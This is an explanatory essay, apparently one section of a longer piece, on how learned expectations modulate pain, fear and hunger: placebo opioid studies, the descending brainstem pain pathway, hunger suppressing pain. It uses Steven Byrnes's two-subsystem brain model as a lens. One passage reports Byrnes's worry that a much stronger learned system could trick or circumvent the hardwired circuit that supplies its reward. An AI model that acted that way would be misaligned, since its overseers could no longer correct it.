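# Cortical control of innate reactions: placebo, fear extinction and appetite

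## Innate reactions, learned predictions and the two-subsystem model of the brain

Pain, fear and hunger are innate reactions, but what a person or an animal has learned can change all of them. Neuroscientists call this top-down control, in which learned expectations, memories or goals act on earlier or more basic stages of processing. Much of it comes from the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. Understanding it matters for treating pain, anxiety and overeating. It also interests some AI safety researchers, because the brain is a working example of a learning system that gets its rewards from hardwired circuits.

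A hot probe hurts a volunteer's arm less when the arm has an inert cream on it that the volunteer believes is a painkiller. This placebo relief involves regions far below the cortex. The University of Sydney's *Placebo pain relief works differently across human body, study finds* (2025) describes a map-like system in the brainstem, with different areas active for relief in the face, arm and leg. A rat that has received shocks after a tone freezes whenever it hears the tone, but stops freezing after enough tones without a shock. A hungry person on a religious fast declines to eat the meal on the table.

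Whether "the cortex overrules instinct" fairly describes any of these cases depends on which step between stimulus and response has changed. Learning seems to override an innate reaction in each case, but the placebo cream may weaken a signal before it reaches the brain, the rat's fear of the tone was itself learned, and the person who fasts may feel as hungry as before.

### From the skin to the cortex

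When a hand touches a hot pan, nerve endings in the skin send signals to the spinal cord, where local circuits start to pull the hand away before the brain is involved. The signals also travel up to the brainstem, which connects the spinal cord to the rest of the brain, runs breathing and heart rate, and coordinates much of an animal's defence. The hypothalamus, a small region above the brainstem, regulates hormones, body temperature and hunger. Signals also reach the cortex and the amygdala, a cluster of cell groups deep in each temporal lobe that is important for learned fear. Other signals travel down from the cortex to the amygdala, hypothalamus and brainstem, and from the brainstem to the spinal cord. The top-down control that the cream suggests would need these downward pathways.

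Nociception is the detection and relay of harmful stimuli. Pain is the felt experience, and nociception can occur without it. For example, a surgeon's incision sets off nociception in an anaesthetised patient who feels nothing. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, gives everyday examples in the discussion of *Inner alignment in the brain* (2020). A runner close to the finish line, or someone eating a favourite spicy dish, still gets signals from the same sensors but probably would not call the experience pain. So a lower pain rating does not by itself show that there was less nociception.

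Reactions also differ in what triggers them. In an innate reaction, genes wire the trigger to the response. If a blob in the visual field grows very fast, a hardwired detector can produce a flinch the first time it happens. In a conditioned reaction, learning attaches the response to a new trigger. A golfer who has more than once heard "Fore!" and then been hit in the face by a ball will start to flinch at the shout. The flinch is much the same, but no gene could have specified that cue. The word "fear" covers both a mouse's innate flight from a looming shadow and a rat's learned reaction to a tone that predicts a shock, which causes a good deal of confusion.

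### What learns and what comes ready-made

Byrnes has built a model of the whole brain around a similar division. It starts from a hypothesis, set out in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, about which regions are useful before they have learned anything. A region learns from scratch if its early outputs help the animal no more than random outputs would, and become useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. Other examples of things that start this way are an artificial neural network with random weights and an empty flash drive. Genes still supply the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each region learns, so learning from scratch differs from the old idea of the blank slate.

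Byrnes estimates that more than 90% of the human brain learns from scratch, including the cortex, the hippocampus, the cerebellum, the amygdala and the striatum (a large structure beneath the cortex that is central to learning from reward). He calls these regions the learning subsystem and the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the steering subsystem. The steering subsystem works from birth, supplies innate drives and reactions, and sends the learning subsystem the signals it learns from. It also has its own sensory processing. In mice, for example, a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird connects directly to one that makes the animal run.

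A "hardwired" circuit, as the term is used here, can still change. For example, a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes an animal more aggressive the more fights it wins. Byrnes likens this to a counter in a computer program, since one stored number goes up but the circuit does not build a model of anything.

Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, use the same two terms and cite recent cell atlases of the mouse brain as evidence for the division. The cortex, striatum and cerebellum contain enormous numbers of neurons but largely repeat the same types, whereas the hypothalamus and brainstem contain a great variety of specialised ones. This is what we would expect if the first group runs a few general learning procedures and the second runs hundreds of separate routines. Chen and Macosko also cite experiments in which stimulating particular cell groups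 in rodents produced thirst, itch or nausea. These cells can evidently generate a drive, although something learned may still be able to restrain them.

The claim about learning from scratch is more open to challenge. A reader of *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 4. The short-term predictor* suggested that learning circuits might start life with some useful settings, and pointed to newborn Virginia opossums, which climb into the mother's pouch and find a teat after a gestation of 11 to 13 days. Byrnes replied that infant rats appear to suckle normally after surgical removal of the cortex. He thinks a newborn could manage by following a smell and turning at obstacles, which a brainstem could control. He would bet against preset learning circuits but says that little else in the model would change if they existed. That seems right for the question of which part controls reward, which depends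 on the exchange of signals between the two parts.

### How a prediction reaches a hardwired circuit

A person's concept of golf, or of a spider, is a pattern of activity in the cortex, and the pattern forms differently in every brain. Genes therefore cannot specify a connection from the "spider" neurons to the circuit that raises the heart rate, so the exchange between the two subsystems requires some form of translation.

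Byrnes calls his translator circuit a short-term predictor. Its context signals carry anything that might be informative, including sights, sounds and the cortical activity that makes up a thought. Its output is a prediction. A fraction of a second later, a supervisory signal indicates what the output should have been. In the golf example, this signal is the flinch that the blow provokes. The circuit strengthens the context connections that tend to be active about 0.3 seconds before the blow, and eventually the shout alone produces the flinch. This is supervised learning. It is faster than learning from reward because the error indicates which way to correct the output, whereas a punishment alone would indicate only that something went wrong.

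A third of a second is too short for most purposes. Digestive enzymes, for example, ought to start flowing well before the food arrives. Byrnes gets longer forecasts by closing a loop: the prediction goes down to a hardwired circuit in the steering subsystem, and that circuit sends back a supervisory signal which may be partly a copy of the prediction. As an equation,

supervisory signal = (1 − *w*) × prediction + *w* × ground truth

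where ground truth is whatever the hardwired circuit works out from its own information, and *w* is a weight between 0 and 1.

When *w* is 0, the circuit is in what Byrnes calls defer-to-predictor mode. The body makes the predicted amount of enzyme, and if the situation stays the same, the prediction is compared with a copy of itself, so the error is zero and nothing changes. If the situation changes, the newer prediction corrects the older one. When *w* is 1, the circuit is in override mode, and the hardwired circuit controls enzyme production whatever the prediction was. It increases production if food is in the mouth and enzymes are lacking, and stops it if enzymes have flowed for a long time and no food has come. Either event creates an error, and the predictor adjusts. Byrnes presents the two modes as a switch for simplicity but expects that the brain often does something in between.

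He proposes hundreds or even thousands of these predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors, each tied to one hardwired signal such as stress hormones, goosebumps or tears. One of them predicts valence, the brain's overall estimate of whether the current thought or plan is good or bad. Thoughts with positive valence persist and guide action, while those with negative valence give way to others. Suppose someone feels cold and thinks of a sweater upstairs. During the half-minute climb they are not yet any warmer, and only the predicted valence keeps them going. Once they put the sweater on, the hardwired circuits detect warmth, and this ground truth replaces the prediction. Valence thus plays roughly the same role as reward and expected reward in machine learning.

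Byrnes admits that he has no decisive proof of these loops. A sympathetic essay in the magazine Asterisk calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

### The objection from top-down control

The steering subsystem is supposed to supply the ground truth from which the rest of the brain learns what is good and bad. But if the cortex can reduce pain and fear and hold off hunger, perhaps it can alter that ground truth. Learned beliefs might then produce their own reward through the steering subsystem, which would act more as a relay than as an independent source.

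The premise also has support outside Byrnes's work. *The Faustian Bargain of Learned Behavior* (2018), an essay from the University of Southern California, argues that anticipation is useful only if an animal can hold back its faster, innate behaviours until a more promising action is ready. The output of the cortex must therefore first inhibit the older systems and then activate selected parts of them. If so, suppressing instinct is part of the cortex's ordinary function. Byrnes has conceded a related point. A reader asked him whether, in defer-to-predictor mode, all the information that guides a person's thoughts comes from the learned part of the brain, even if it passes through the steering subsystem on the way, and he basically said yes.

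The two-subsystem model has always included learned input: genes fix the rule that the steering subsystem applies, but some of the rule's inputs are learned predictions from Thought Assessors. In a later note to *Inner alignment in the brain*, Byrnes writes that the cortex recommends a hormone change and that the hypothalamus and brainstem "might or might not comply". He also describes a case where they don't. When an animal short of salt meets a cue for a salty taste, the cue's learned valence is negative, but a separate predictor signals that salt is coming. The hardwired circuits, which also register the deficiency, then make the overall valence positive.

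This reply answers the objection that any learned influence would refute the model, but it is weaker against a more careful version. Audits keep self-reported income accurate, and the ground truth term in the equation plays the same role in the brain. Learned input through the prediction term is harmless as long as ground truth arrives often enough to correct it. If an expectation could also change the ground truth, or keep *w* near zero indefinitely, a false belief could go on confirming itself. The model also faces the opposite problem of being untestable if every case of top-down control counts as "input to a hardwired rule". When a reader suggested that a much stronger cortex could find ways to trick or circumvent the steering subsystem, Byrnes agreed that this worried him, though he had artificial systems in mind.

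### Four places where control could act

Top-down control could act at any of four stages: the incoming signal, the innate reaction, the evaluation and report of what has happened, and the action taken. The objection is weakest for action and grows stronger at earlier stages, so it helps to start with action.

A person who fasts may differ from other hungry people only in what they do. The stomach's signals still arrive, the hypothalamus responds, hunger feels unpleasant, and food would still be rewarding. Byrnes holds that a hunger striker's devotion to freedom also rests on innate social drives such as pride, so two products of the steering subsystem are in conflict. Declining food could leave the hunger signal intact even if that account of political conviction is wrong.

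Evaluation and report are harder to interpret. A volunteer who rates a hot probe at 40 out of 100 instead of 60 may be using the scale differently, perhaps to please the experimenter, which has no bearing on reward. Or the probe may feel less bad, which would matter because valence shapes later choices in Byrnes's model. A rating cannot distinguish these possibilities. Testing whether the volunteer afterwards learns to avoid the probe any less would be more informative.

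When the change occurs at the stage of the innate reaction, the danger signal arrives in full, but the animal freezes less or releases less stress hormone. A learned prediction of safety may have served as an input to the hardwired rule, which the model allows. Alternatively, the hardwired circuit may have adjusted one of its own settings after repeated exposure, as Byrnes suggested in 2020 for people who get over a fear of spiders. Or the cortex may have inhibited the circuit directly, as described in the essay on learned behaviour. Of these, only direct inhibition could conflict with the model, and only if it suppressed the teaching signals as well as the movement.

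The rat's fear of the tone may not belong at this stage. The model puts the amygdala in the learning subsystem, so this fear is a learned prediction that drives a hardwired freezing circuit in the brainstem. If the cortex quiets the amygdala, one part of the learning subsystem is restraining another, and the freezing circuit receives no command. Suppressing a conditioned fear therefore does not necessarily override an innate reaction. The response to a looming shadow is a better test because its trigger is hardwired too.

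Control over the incoming signal would be the most serious case. If an expectation reduces the nociceptive signals that pass the spinal cord, the hardwired circuits above receive less evidence of harm, and they check the prediction against input it has already altered. However, the brainstem cells that control this gating belong to the steering subsystem, and danger or hunger can trigger it without a placebo.

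## The descending pain system and why danger or hunger can suppress pain

Nerve fibres from the skin end in the dorsal horn, the rear part of the spinal cord's grey matter, where they pass nociceptive signals to cells that project to the brain. A descending pathway from the brainstem controls how much of this signalling reaches the brain. Danger can suppress pain through this pathway, whereas hunger suppresses some kinds of pain elsewhere in the brainstem. Some apparent cortical control may therefore be one innate need taking priority over another.

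### From the midbrain to the spinal cord

The periaqueductal gray (PAG) surrounds a fluid-filled canal in the midbrain and coordinates defensive behaviour such as freezing and flight. It receives nociceptive signals from the spinal cord, along with input from the hypothalamus, the amygdala and the cortex. Its most important output for pain goes to the rostral ventromedial medulla (RVM), lower in the brainstem (van Strien and Hollmann, 2025, *Pain Perception and Modulation*). RVM axons run down to the dorsal horn, where they can reduce how much transmitter incoming fibres release or make the neurons that receive those fibres' signals harder to excite.

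In 1969 the psychologist David Reynolds reported that he had operated on the abdomens of conscious rats using only electrical stimulation of the PAG to control their pain. Stimulating the PAG relieves pain in people too. The review *Cellular and circuit diversity determines the impact of endogenous opioids* cites experiments in which naloxone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors, prevented this relief. Stimulation also increases the release of enkephalin, an opioid the brain makes itself, so the relief evidently comes from the brain's own opioids.

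The same pathway can increase pain. In the early 1980s the neurologist Howard Fields and his colleagues recorded from single RVM cells in lightly anaesthetised rats while they heated the tail. Just before the tail flicked away, some cells fired a burst and others fell silent. Fields called these ON cells and OFF cells, respectively. ON cells facilitate nociceptive signals in the dorsal horn, and OFF cells inhibit them. A third group, NEUTRAL cells, does not change its firing with the reflex, and its role is still unclear.

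Opioids shift the balance between ON and OFF cells. Morphine inhibits ON cells directly because they carry the µ-opioid receptor. It acts on OFF cells indirectly, by weakening the inhibition from other neurons that normally silences them during heat, so they keep firing. The dorsal horn then receives less facilitation and more inhibition, which delays or prevents the tail flick.

The textbook account of a similar release from inhibition in the PAG, where opioids quiet the inhibitory cells that hold back output to the RVM, is probably too simple. Kimmey, Ejoh and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent state-control of endogenous opioid analgesia*, found that most mouse PAG cells that carry the µ-opioid receptor are excitatory. Dividing RVM cells into ON and OFF types is also a simplification. Almeida and Tavares (2026), in *Descending Pain Modulation Across Pain States*, report that attempts to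 find a genetic marker for these types have given partly conflicting results. François, Low and colleagues (2017) identified inhibitory RVM neurons that control enkephalin-producing cells in the spinal cord, and through them the threshold for mechanical pain. Brain regions that process stress can recruit this circuit.

Some descending control does not depend on opioids. The locus coeruleus, another brainstem nucleus, reduces pain by releasing noradrenaline in the spinal cord, so pain relief that persists after naloxone may still come from the brainstem.

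### Wounded soldiers and shocked rats

During the Second World War the American anaesthetist Henry Beecher questioned 215 seriously wounded soldiers in forward hospitals. In *Pain in Men Wounded in Battle* (1946) he reported that about three quarters of them were not in enough pain to want anything for it. When he later studied civilian men with surgical wounds, more than 80% wanted a painkiller. The soldiers had not lost all feeling, because men who said their wounds did not hurt would still complain about a clumsily inserted needle.

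These famous observations prove little about why the soldiers reported less pain than civilians. Many of the soldiers had already had morphine, and Beecher could only question men who had survived and were alert. Soldiers may also be less willing to complain than civilians, and a shell wound differs from a surgeon's incision. Even if the difference in pain was real, his data can't show whether relief or danger caused it. Beecher thought the soldiers felt less pain because they were relieved that a wound meant escape from the battlefield, whereas for a civilian a wound was a disaster. If the cause was instead stress-induced analgesia, the reduction of pain by stress, then the danger itself reduced the soldiers' pain.

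In *Opioid and Nonopioid Mechanisms of Stress Analgesia* (1980), James Lewis, Timothy Cannon and John Liebeskind gave rats inescapable footshock, either intermittently over about 30 minutes or continuously for about 3 minutes. They then timed how long each rat took to flick its tail away from heat. Both kinds of shock made the rats slower. Naloxone blocked the effect of the intermittent shock but not that of the continuous shock. Dexamethasone, which suppresses the pituitary's release of stress hormones and of the opioid beta-endorphin, also blocked only the effect of the intermittent shock.

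Shock therefore reduces responses to pain by at least two mechanisms, only one of which depends on opioids whose effects naloxone can block. The tail flick is also a better measure than Beecher's, because it is a spinal reflex and isn't affected by stoicism or a wish to please. However, stress can slow the reflex by affecting the muscles or cooling the tail. The shocks were also painful, so it is hard to separate the effect of danger from that of earlier pain.

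### Pain in competition with other needs

In *State-dependent opioid control of pain* (2004), Fields described the descending pathway as a single circuit that can either inhibit or facilitate pain. Two years later he set out a general theory based on this pathway, the motivation-decision model. An injured animal often cannot tend its wound while it flees, fights, eats or drinks. According to the model, the brain continually weighs the injury against current threats, possible rewards and the needs of the body. If something else matters more, OFF cells become active and the animal responds less to the injury. If the injury matters most, ON cells become active and pain increases. The "decision" is the outcome of this weighing and need not be conscious.

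Suppression has to be temporary, because pain also teaches an animal what to avoid. *The Perception and Endogenous Modulation of Pain* (Ossipov, 2012) describes people with mutations that leave them unable to feel pain. They suffer repeated fractures, burns and infections, and many die in childhood.

The model explains why a fleeing animal might ignore a wound, but it could explain almost any result after the fact. If pain falls, we can say another need mattered more, and if it doesn't, we can say no other need did. Testing the model requires a competing need that the experimenter can set in advance.

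### Hunger and lasting pain

Experimenters can control hunger by withholding food for a fixed time. Neuroscience News' *Being Hungry Turns Off Perception of Chronic Pain* reports that Amber Alhadeff, Nicholas Betley and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania (2018) compared mice that had not eaten for 24 hours with well-fed mice. Hunger did not change how the mice reacted to brief pain. But when the researchers injected an irritant that inflames the paw, the hungry mice spent less time licking it, much like mice that had received an anti-inflammatory painkiller. Unlike well-fed mice, hungry mice also did not avoid a place where they had experienced inflammatory pain.

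The result on avoidance matters most for the question of reward. A mouse might lick its paw less only because it is busy looking for food, but its failure to avoid the place suggests that hunger has weakened the signal that teaches avoidance. (Hunger might instead have made the mice readier to explore everywhere, including places they disliked.)

The researchers then artificially activated AgRP neurons, hypothalamic cells that hunger switches on. This again reduced inflammatory pain and left brief pain intact. AgRP neurons project to many parts of the brain, so the team activated each projection separately. Only the projection to the parabrachial nucleus, a brainstem relay that passes danger signals to the amygdala and other forebrain regions, suppressed the pain. This projection consists of only about 300 cells. Hunger's effect depends on neuropeptide Y (NPY), a signalling molecule that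 acts in the parabrachial nucleus, and blocking its receptors brought the pain back.

This supports Fields's central idea but not his choice of circuit. Hunger acts on nociceptive signals in the parabrachial nucleus, after they have left the spinal cord, which may be why it spares the response to a hot surface. A hungry animal still needs to pull its paw away from heat at once, but it can delay resting an inflamed paw. Beecher's soldiers showed a similar pattern, reporting little pain from a wound but objecting to a needle. Fasting also reduces inflammation in mice, so some of its effect may begin at the injury, but the experiments with activated neurons and blocked receptors show that this cannot be the whole explanation.

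In 2025 Betley's laboratory and collaborators at two other institutions identified the cells on which NPY acts. According to Penn Today, they observed neurons in the lateral parabrachial nucleus that have the Y1 receptor, one of the receptors for NPY. These neurons fired briefly in response to brief pain but kept firing steadily during lasting pain, even after its outward signs had faded. Hunger, thirst and fear all reduced lasting pain, and NPY released during these more urgent states quietened the Y1 neurons. Nitsan Goldstein, who worked on the study, calls this a "built-in override switch". Here one innate system overrides another, and both are below the cortex.

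Pain can also suppress hunger. In *A distinct parabrachial–to–lateral hypothalamus circuit for motivational suppression of feeding by nociception* (2021), Phua, Tan and colleagues activated pain-responsive parabrachial neurons that project to the hypothalamus. The mice ate less often and worked less hard for food. If hunger always suppressed pain, a seriously injured animal would keep foraging. Which need prevails presumably depends on the strength of each. Consistent with this, mice scratch an itch less the longer they have gone without food.

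### One group of midbrain cells, several triggers

The PAG also responds to more than one kind of situation. Kimmey and colleagues put a fluorescent sensor for enkephalin into the PAG of mice to track its release second by second. A drop of 55 °C water on the paw made enkephalin fall for at least 30 seconds, while nearby neurons with µ-opioid receptors became more active. Capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot, causes longer pain. After an injection of it, enkephalin fell in the first 15 minutes, then rose above its starting level by the end of the first hour.

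They found a related change during recovery from injury. Three days after an injection that inflamed the hind paws, the opioid-sensitive neurons responded more strongly than usual to heat. By three weeks this extra response had gone, although the paws were still swollen. Naltrexone, which like naloxone blocks opioid receptors, brought it back. The brain's own opioids had apparently been suppressing the response.

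Two more tests involved expectation. In the first, 14 mice heard a series of tones, waited 20 seconds and then received a shock. Enkephalin rose before the shock and fell sharply once it began. The next day, in a different chamber and without shocks, the tones had almost no effect.

The other test was a mouse version of placebo relief. The mice could move between two connected chambers and learned that one had a hot floor and the other was comfortable. The experimenters then heated the comfortable side. For the first 90 seconds, these mice showed fewer signs of pain there than mice without the training, and their opioid-sensitive neurons were less active. Enkephalin was also higher in the six trained females than in five untrained ones. The relief faded as the heat continued.

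Kimmey and colleagues conclude that enkephalin-releasing neurons drive pain relief in recovery, learned fear and placebo. The evidence that they drive it is weaker than the summary suggests, because most of the experiments measured enkephalin without changing it. In the one causal test, five mice whose enkephalin neurons were activated with light showed fewer signs of pain on a heated plate than five controls. This shows that the cells can reduce pain. To show that placebo relief or recovery depends on them, researchers would have to silence them and see the relief disappear. The fear result is the weakest of the three, because enkephalin already rose during the first few trials, before the mice had much chance to learn, and nobody measured pain in that test. Still, this midbrain system responds to inflammation as well as to expectation, so it is unlikely to exist specifically to produce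 placebo relief.

### What needs the cortex

In the hunger experiments, activating a projection from the hypothalamus to the brainstem was enough to suppress pain, so the cortex did not have to start the process. The mice had an intact cortex, however, and the experiments do not rule out a contribution from it. Learned food cues also affect AgRP neurons. But the basic mechanism for weighing hunger against injury seems to be innate. Shock can probably also reduce pain without the cortex, since nociceptive signals reach the PAG directly from the spinal cord.

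Pain suppression triggered by learned danger requires more than the brainstem, though not necessarily the cortex. Rats respond less to pain when they return to a chamber where they earlier received shocks. In *The Amygdala Is Essential for the Expression of Conditional Hypoalgesia* (1992), Fred Helmstetter found that damage to the amygdala abolished this effect. A learned prediction triggers a hardwired response, as it does when a rat freezes at a tone it has learned to fear.

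The strongest argument for cortical control of pain comes from beliefs that no simple cue could convey, such as a soldier's understanding that his wound means he is going home. The cortex has connections through which such beliefs could affect pain. For example, a direct projection from the prefrontal cortex to the PAG takes part in placebo relief in rats. Almeida and Tavares also describe a route by which the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, increases nociceptive signals in the spinal cord. The parabrachial nucleus seems less involved in expectation. *A review of descending pain modulation in humans* reports that imaging studies detect its links with the PAG and RVM during and after a painful stimulus, but not while people wait for one.

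This weakens the objection that pain relief shows the cortex controlling its own ground truth. When hunger stops a mouse from learning to avoid a painful place, the teaching signal has probably changed. The steering subsystem has combined two of its own inputs, injury and lack of food, by a largely innate rule, without any false belief. A reduced pain signal is therefore poor evidence of cortical control unless the experiment also rules out stress, hunger and other competing needs. The objection keeps some force because a learned expectation that reaches the PAG can use the same descending system without a competing need.

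## How expected relief releases the brain's own opioids

Hunger and danger suppress pain when another need takes priority. A placebo relieves pain without a competing need, by changing only what the person or animal expects. If expectation acts through the same opioid circuits in the brainstem, blocking opioid receptors with a drug such as naloxone should bring the pain back. Many experiments have found that it does, and recent work in rodents has traced how an expectation in the cortex could reach those circuits.

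### Naloxone after dental surgery

Jon Levine, Newton Gordon and Howard Fields reported the first such test in *The Mechanism of Placebo Analgesia* (1978). They gave about fifty patients an injection of naloxone or a placebo three hours after surgery to remove impacted wisdom teeth, and another an hour later. Neither the patients nor the staff knew which injection was which. Patients who got naloxone first reported more pain than those who got the placebo first.

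The researchers then divided the patients who had received the placebo first into responders, whose pain fell or stayed level over the next hour, and non-responders, whose pain rose. When the second injection was naloxone, the responders' pain increased to the level the non-responders had reached. Naloxone had no effect on the non-responders.

These results suggest that expecting relief made the responders' brains release opioids, which naloxone then blocked. However, every patient got an injection, so there was no untreated group for comparison. Pain after surgery rises and falls on its own, so some responders may just have been recovering. Surgery and stress also release opioids, and blocking those would increase pain even if placebos did nothing. Gracely and colleagues (1983) later found that naloxone could increase pain after surgery by a mechanism separate from the placebo effect.

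Grevert, Albert and Goldstein (1983) avoided this problem by moving to the laboratory, where they caused arm pain with a tourniquet and gave naloxone without the volunteers' knowledge. Naloxone had little effect on the pain itself but weakened the placebo relief without eliminating it. The 2011 review *Placebo Analgesia, Acupuncture and Sham Surgery* reports the opposite effect with proglumide, which increases placebo relief. This drug blocks cholecystokinin, a transmitter that counteracts opioids.

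### Imaging opioid release

Naloxone reaches the whole body, so these experiments could not show where the opioids acted. Positron emission tomography (PET) can give some idea. The volunteer receives a weakly radioactive tracer that binds to µ-opioid receptors. The Scientist's *How Does the Placebo Effect Work?* explains that the brain's own opioids compete for the same receptors, so less tracer binds where more opioid is present.

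Jon-Kar Zubieta and colleagues (2005) used this method on 14 healthy young men. They infused salt solution into the jaw muscle to cause steady pain, and in one session they also gave a placebo described as a painkiller. Tracer binding fell in several regions, including the rostral (front) part of the anterior cingulate cortex, or rACC, and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Tor Wager and colleagues (2007), who used heat and a placebo cream, also found signs of opioid release in the PAG. Release there tended to rise and fall with release in the rACC.

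PET takes many minutes to form an image, so it gives little information about the order of events. It also cannot show that the opioids caused the relief. Testing that requires blocking them.

### Naloxone in the scanner

Eippert, Bingel and colleagues (2009), in *Activation of the Opioidergic Descending Pain Control System Underlies Placebo Analgesia*, combined naloxone with functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They recruited 48 men and analysed data from 40. Each man had two identical inert creams on his forearm and believed that one was lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. During training, the researchers secretly lowered the heat under the "lidocaine" from a level he had rated 80 out of 100 to one he had rated 40.

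Both groups had learned to expect the same relief before one received naloxone and the other saline. In the test, both patches of skin got the same heat, at a level of 60. Men on saline rated the pain 36% lower under the placebo cream, and men on naloxone only 10% lower. Ratings for the other patch were almost identical in the two groups, so naloxone had not simply made the heat more painful. That possibility had been the main doubt about the dental study.

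With saline, the placebo also increased activity in the hypothalamus, PAG and RVM, and the rACC and PAG became more closely coupled. Naloxone abolished this increase in coupling. The frontal responses appeared only in the first half of each 20-second burst of heat, whereas pain-related activity fell mostly in the second half. Eippert and colleagues suggest that the cortex starts the process and the brainstem then keeps it going until the heat stops.

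The researchers write in their summary that the coupling predicted the size of the relief. However, its correlation with pain ratings in the saline group was only 0.28, and the significant result was the difference between this and the correlation of −0.33 in the naloxone group. Coupling also can't show which region influences the other. The 10% reduction in pain ratings that remained under naloxone came without any matching change in brain activity or sweating. The researchers suspect that the men were keeping their ratings consistent with earlier ones, in which case this remaining reduction didn't reflect a change in the pain they felt.

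If the brainstem reduces incoming signals, the change should be visible in the spinal cord. In *Direct Evidence for Spinal Cord Involvement in Placebo Analgesia* (2009), Eippert and three colleagues scanned the spinal cord in the necks of 13 volunteers while heating the forearm. The dorsal horn responded less to the heat when the skin was treated with a placebo cream. If the result holds, it shows control over the incoming signal, the most serious of the four cases. But the sample was small, the cord is thin and moves with every breath, and the team did not test whether opioids were responsible. *Cortico-midbrain-spinal mechanisms underlying placebo analgesia* (2026) reported that connectivity between the midbrain and the spinal cord statistically accounts for part of the link between expected and perceived pain. Larger studies of the brain are less encouraging. *Placebo treatment affects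 brain systems related to affective and cognitive processes* found relief in 392 people without any drop in nociceptive activity.

### Mice that expect a cooler floor

In animal experiments, researchers can switch a pathway on or off, which they cannot do with scanning. For *Neural circuit basis of placebo pain relief*, Chen, Niehaus and colleagues (2024) put mice in a box with two chambers that looked different. For three days both floors were at a comfortable 30 °C. For the next three days each mouse started in a chamber with a painful 48 °C floor and could escape to the other, which stayed at 30 °C. On the seventh day both floors were at 48 °C.

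In this test, the ten trained mice stayed longer in the second chamber than the nine untrained ones, and took longer to lick their paws, rear up or jump after entering it, so temperature alone did not determine their behavior. The relief lasted about 45 seconds, and other mice still showed it a week after training. When both floors were at 30 °C on the final day, trained mice showed no preference, so they had not simply come to like the second chamber.

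Naloxone eliminated the relief when given before the test, but not when given during training. Mice can apparently learn to expect relief without opioids, and need opioids only for the expectation to reduce pain. The training result is harder to interpret, though, because three days of saline injections during training weakened the later relief, and naloxone prevented this loss. The injections probably stressed the mice and released opioids, as shock does in rats, so the hot floor hurt less and the mice had less relief to learn about.

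To find the pathway, Chen and colleagues labelled rACC neurons that were active during training. Many of their axons ended in the pontine nucleus, a brainstem region that relays signals from the cortex to the cerebellum and had no established role in pain. Using miniature microscopes mounted on the heads of six mice, the team followed 205 of the neurons that project there from before training until the test. Over the training days, these neurons became more active as the mouse crossed into the second chamber, but not as it crossed back. Their activity did not depend on running speed, and painful heat did not change their average activity, so they seem to respond to expected relief rather than to pain.

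On the test day, their activity fell after the mouse reached the hot second chamber, and by the last crossing the response was weak. This bears on the objection that a learned belief could replace the brain's ground truth. The expectation reduced pain, but the floor stayed hot and the relief ended in less than a minute, so the false belief did not keep confirming itself.

The researchers then used light to silence the ends of these axons in the pontine nucleus as trained mice entered the second chamber, and most of the relief disappeared. Silencing the pathway also made untrained mice pull their paws away from an ordinary hot plate sooner, and activating it made them slower to do so. The pathway can therefore reduce pain without any training, which makes the first result harder to interpret. If silencing makes all heat more painful, trained mice would lick their paws sooner whether or not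 it had removed a placebo effect. Silencing the pathway in untrained mice during the two-chamber test would help to distinguish a loss of placebo relief from a general increase in pain.

The next steps in the chain are less certain. About 65% of neurons in the pontine nucleus express the genes for µ-opioid receptors, δ-opioid receptors or both, and silencing those that express the δ-receptor gene again abolished the relief. Further along the chain, some Purkinje cells, which carry the output of the cerebellar cortex, also became more active at the crossing. Chen and colleagues recorded from these cells but did not silence them. They also cite a study in which people who had had a cerebellar stroke showed less placebo relief.

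### Do these mice show a placebo effect?

The relief depended heavily on being in the box. Elsewhere, trained mice were as sensitive to heat, pressure and an irritant chemical as untrained ones. Inside the box, with both floors comfortable, trained mice paid less attention to a paw injected with the irritant, but only for the first three minutes.

In another check, the researchers blocked the opening and confined trained mice to one chamber with a hot floor. The mice showed signs of pain equally soon in either chamber. Perhaps seeing the second chamber isn't enough to bring relief, and the mouse has to escape into it. But each group had only five mice, and all of them had been trained, so we can't tell whether both groups felt some relief or neither did.

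The journal's referees doubted that this was a model of placebo. One asked the researchers to drop the word "placebo", because the mice had learned to anticipate less pain and were not responding to a treatment. Another thought that the mice might have learned to avoid the first chamber. The same referee pointed out that patients can get relief just from believing a doctor who says a pill is a painkiller, and that this part of the placebo effect is harder to study in animals. Chen and colleagues kept the word, replying that human experiments also train people, by secretly lowering the heat applied to skin covered with a cream.

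That defence is partly fair, because Eippert's volunteers had this kind of training. But experiments on mice can't show how a spoken sentence reduces pain, and beliefs that come from being told something seemed to depend most on the cortex.

### From the prefrontal cortex to the PAG

Two other groups used a treatment as the cue and found a more direct route. In *Opioidergic activation of the descending pain inhibitory system underlies placebo analgesia*, Neyama, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied rats with a nerve injury in one hind leg, which makes even light pressure on the paw painful for weeks. For four days the rats received injections of gabapentin, a non-opioid painkiller. On the fifth day they received only saline, but they still tolerated more pressure after the injection than before it.

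The team found that this relief depends on two kinds of neuron in the medial prefrontal cortex. Large excitatory neurons in a deep layer send axons to the ventrolateral part of the PAG and can start descending pain control. Smaller neurons nearby, most of them inhibitory, have µ-opioid receptors and reduce the large neurons' activity. Opioids suppress the inhibitory neurons, which allows the large ones to excite the PAG. Morphine keeps OFF cells firing in the RVM by the same principle, called disinhibition.

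Neyama and colleagues tested each part with artificial receptors that let a drug switch chosen neurons on or off. When they activated the neurons that carry µ-opioid receptors, which opioids normally inhibit, the placebo no longer worked. Suppressing the neurons that project to the PAG also made the relief much smaller. Neither manipulation increased pain in injured rats that had not had the placebo training, so the problem in Chen's experiment seems less serious here, though it may remain because these rats were already very sensitive and had little room to get worse. The experiments changed the activity of opioid-sensitive neurons but did not measure opioids in the prefrontal cortex, so opioid release there is still an inference.

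Giulia Livrizzi, Janie Chang-Weinberg and colleagues measured opioids in the PAG. They posted the work as a preprint, *Top-down control of the descending pain modulatory system drives placebo analgesia*, and published it in *Neuron* in 2026. They adapted a human procedure for mice. In the human version, people first experience real relief together with a treatment and later get only the treatment's cues. According to BrainPost's *How Do Pain Pathways Drive the Placebo Effect?*, the mouse version paired the surroundings with either morphine or saline.

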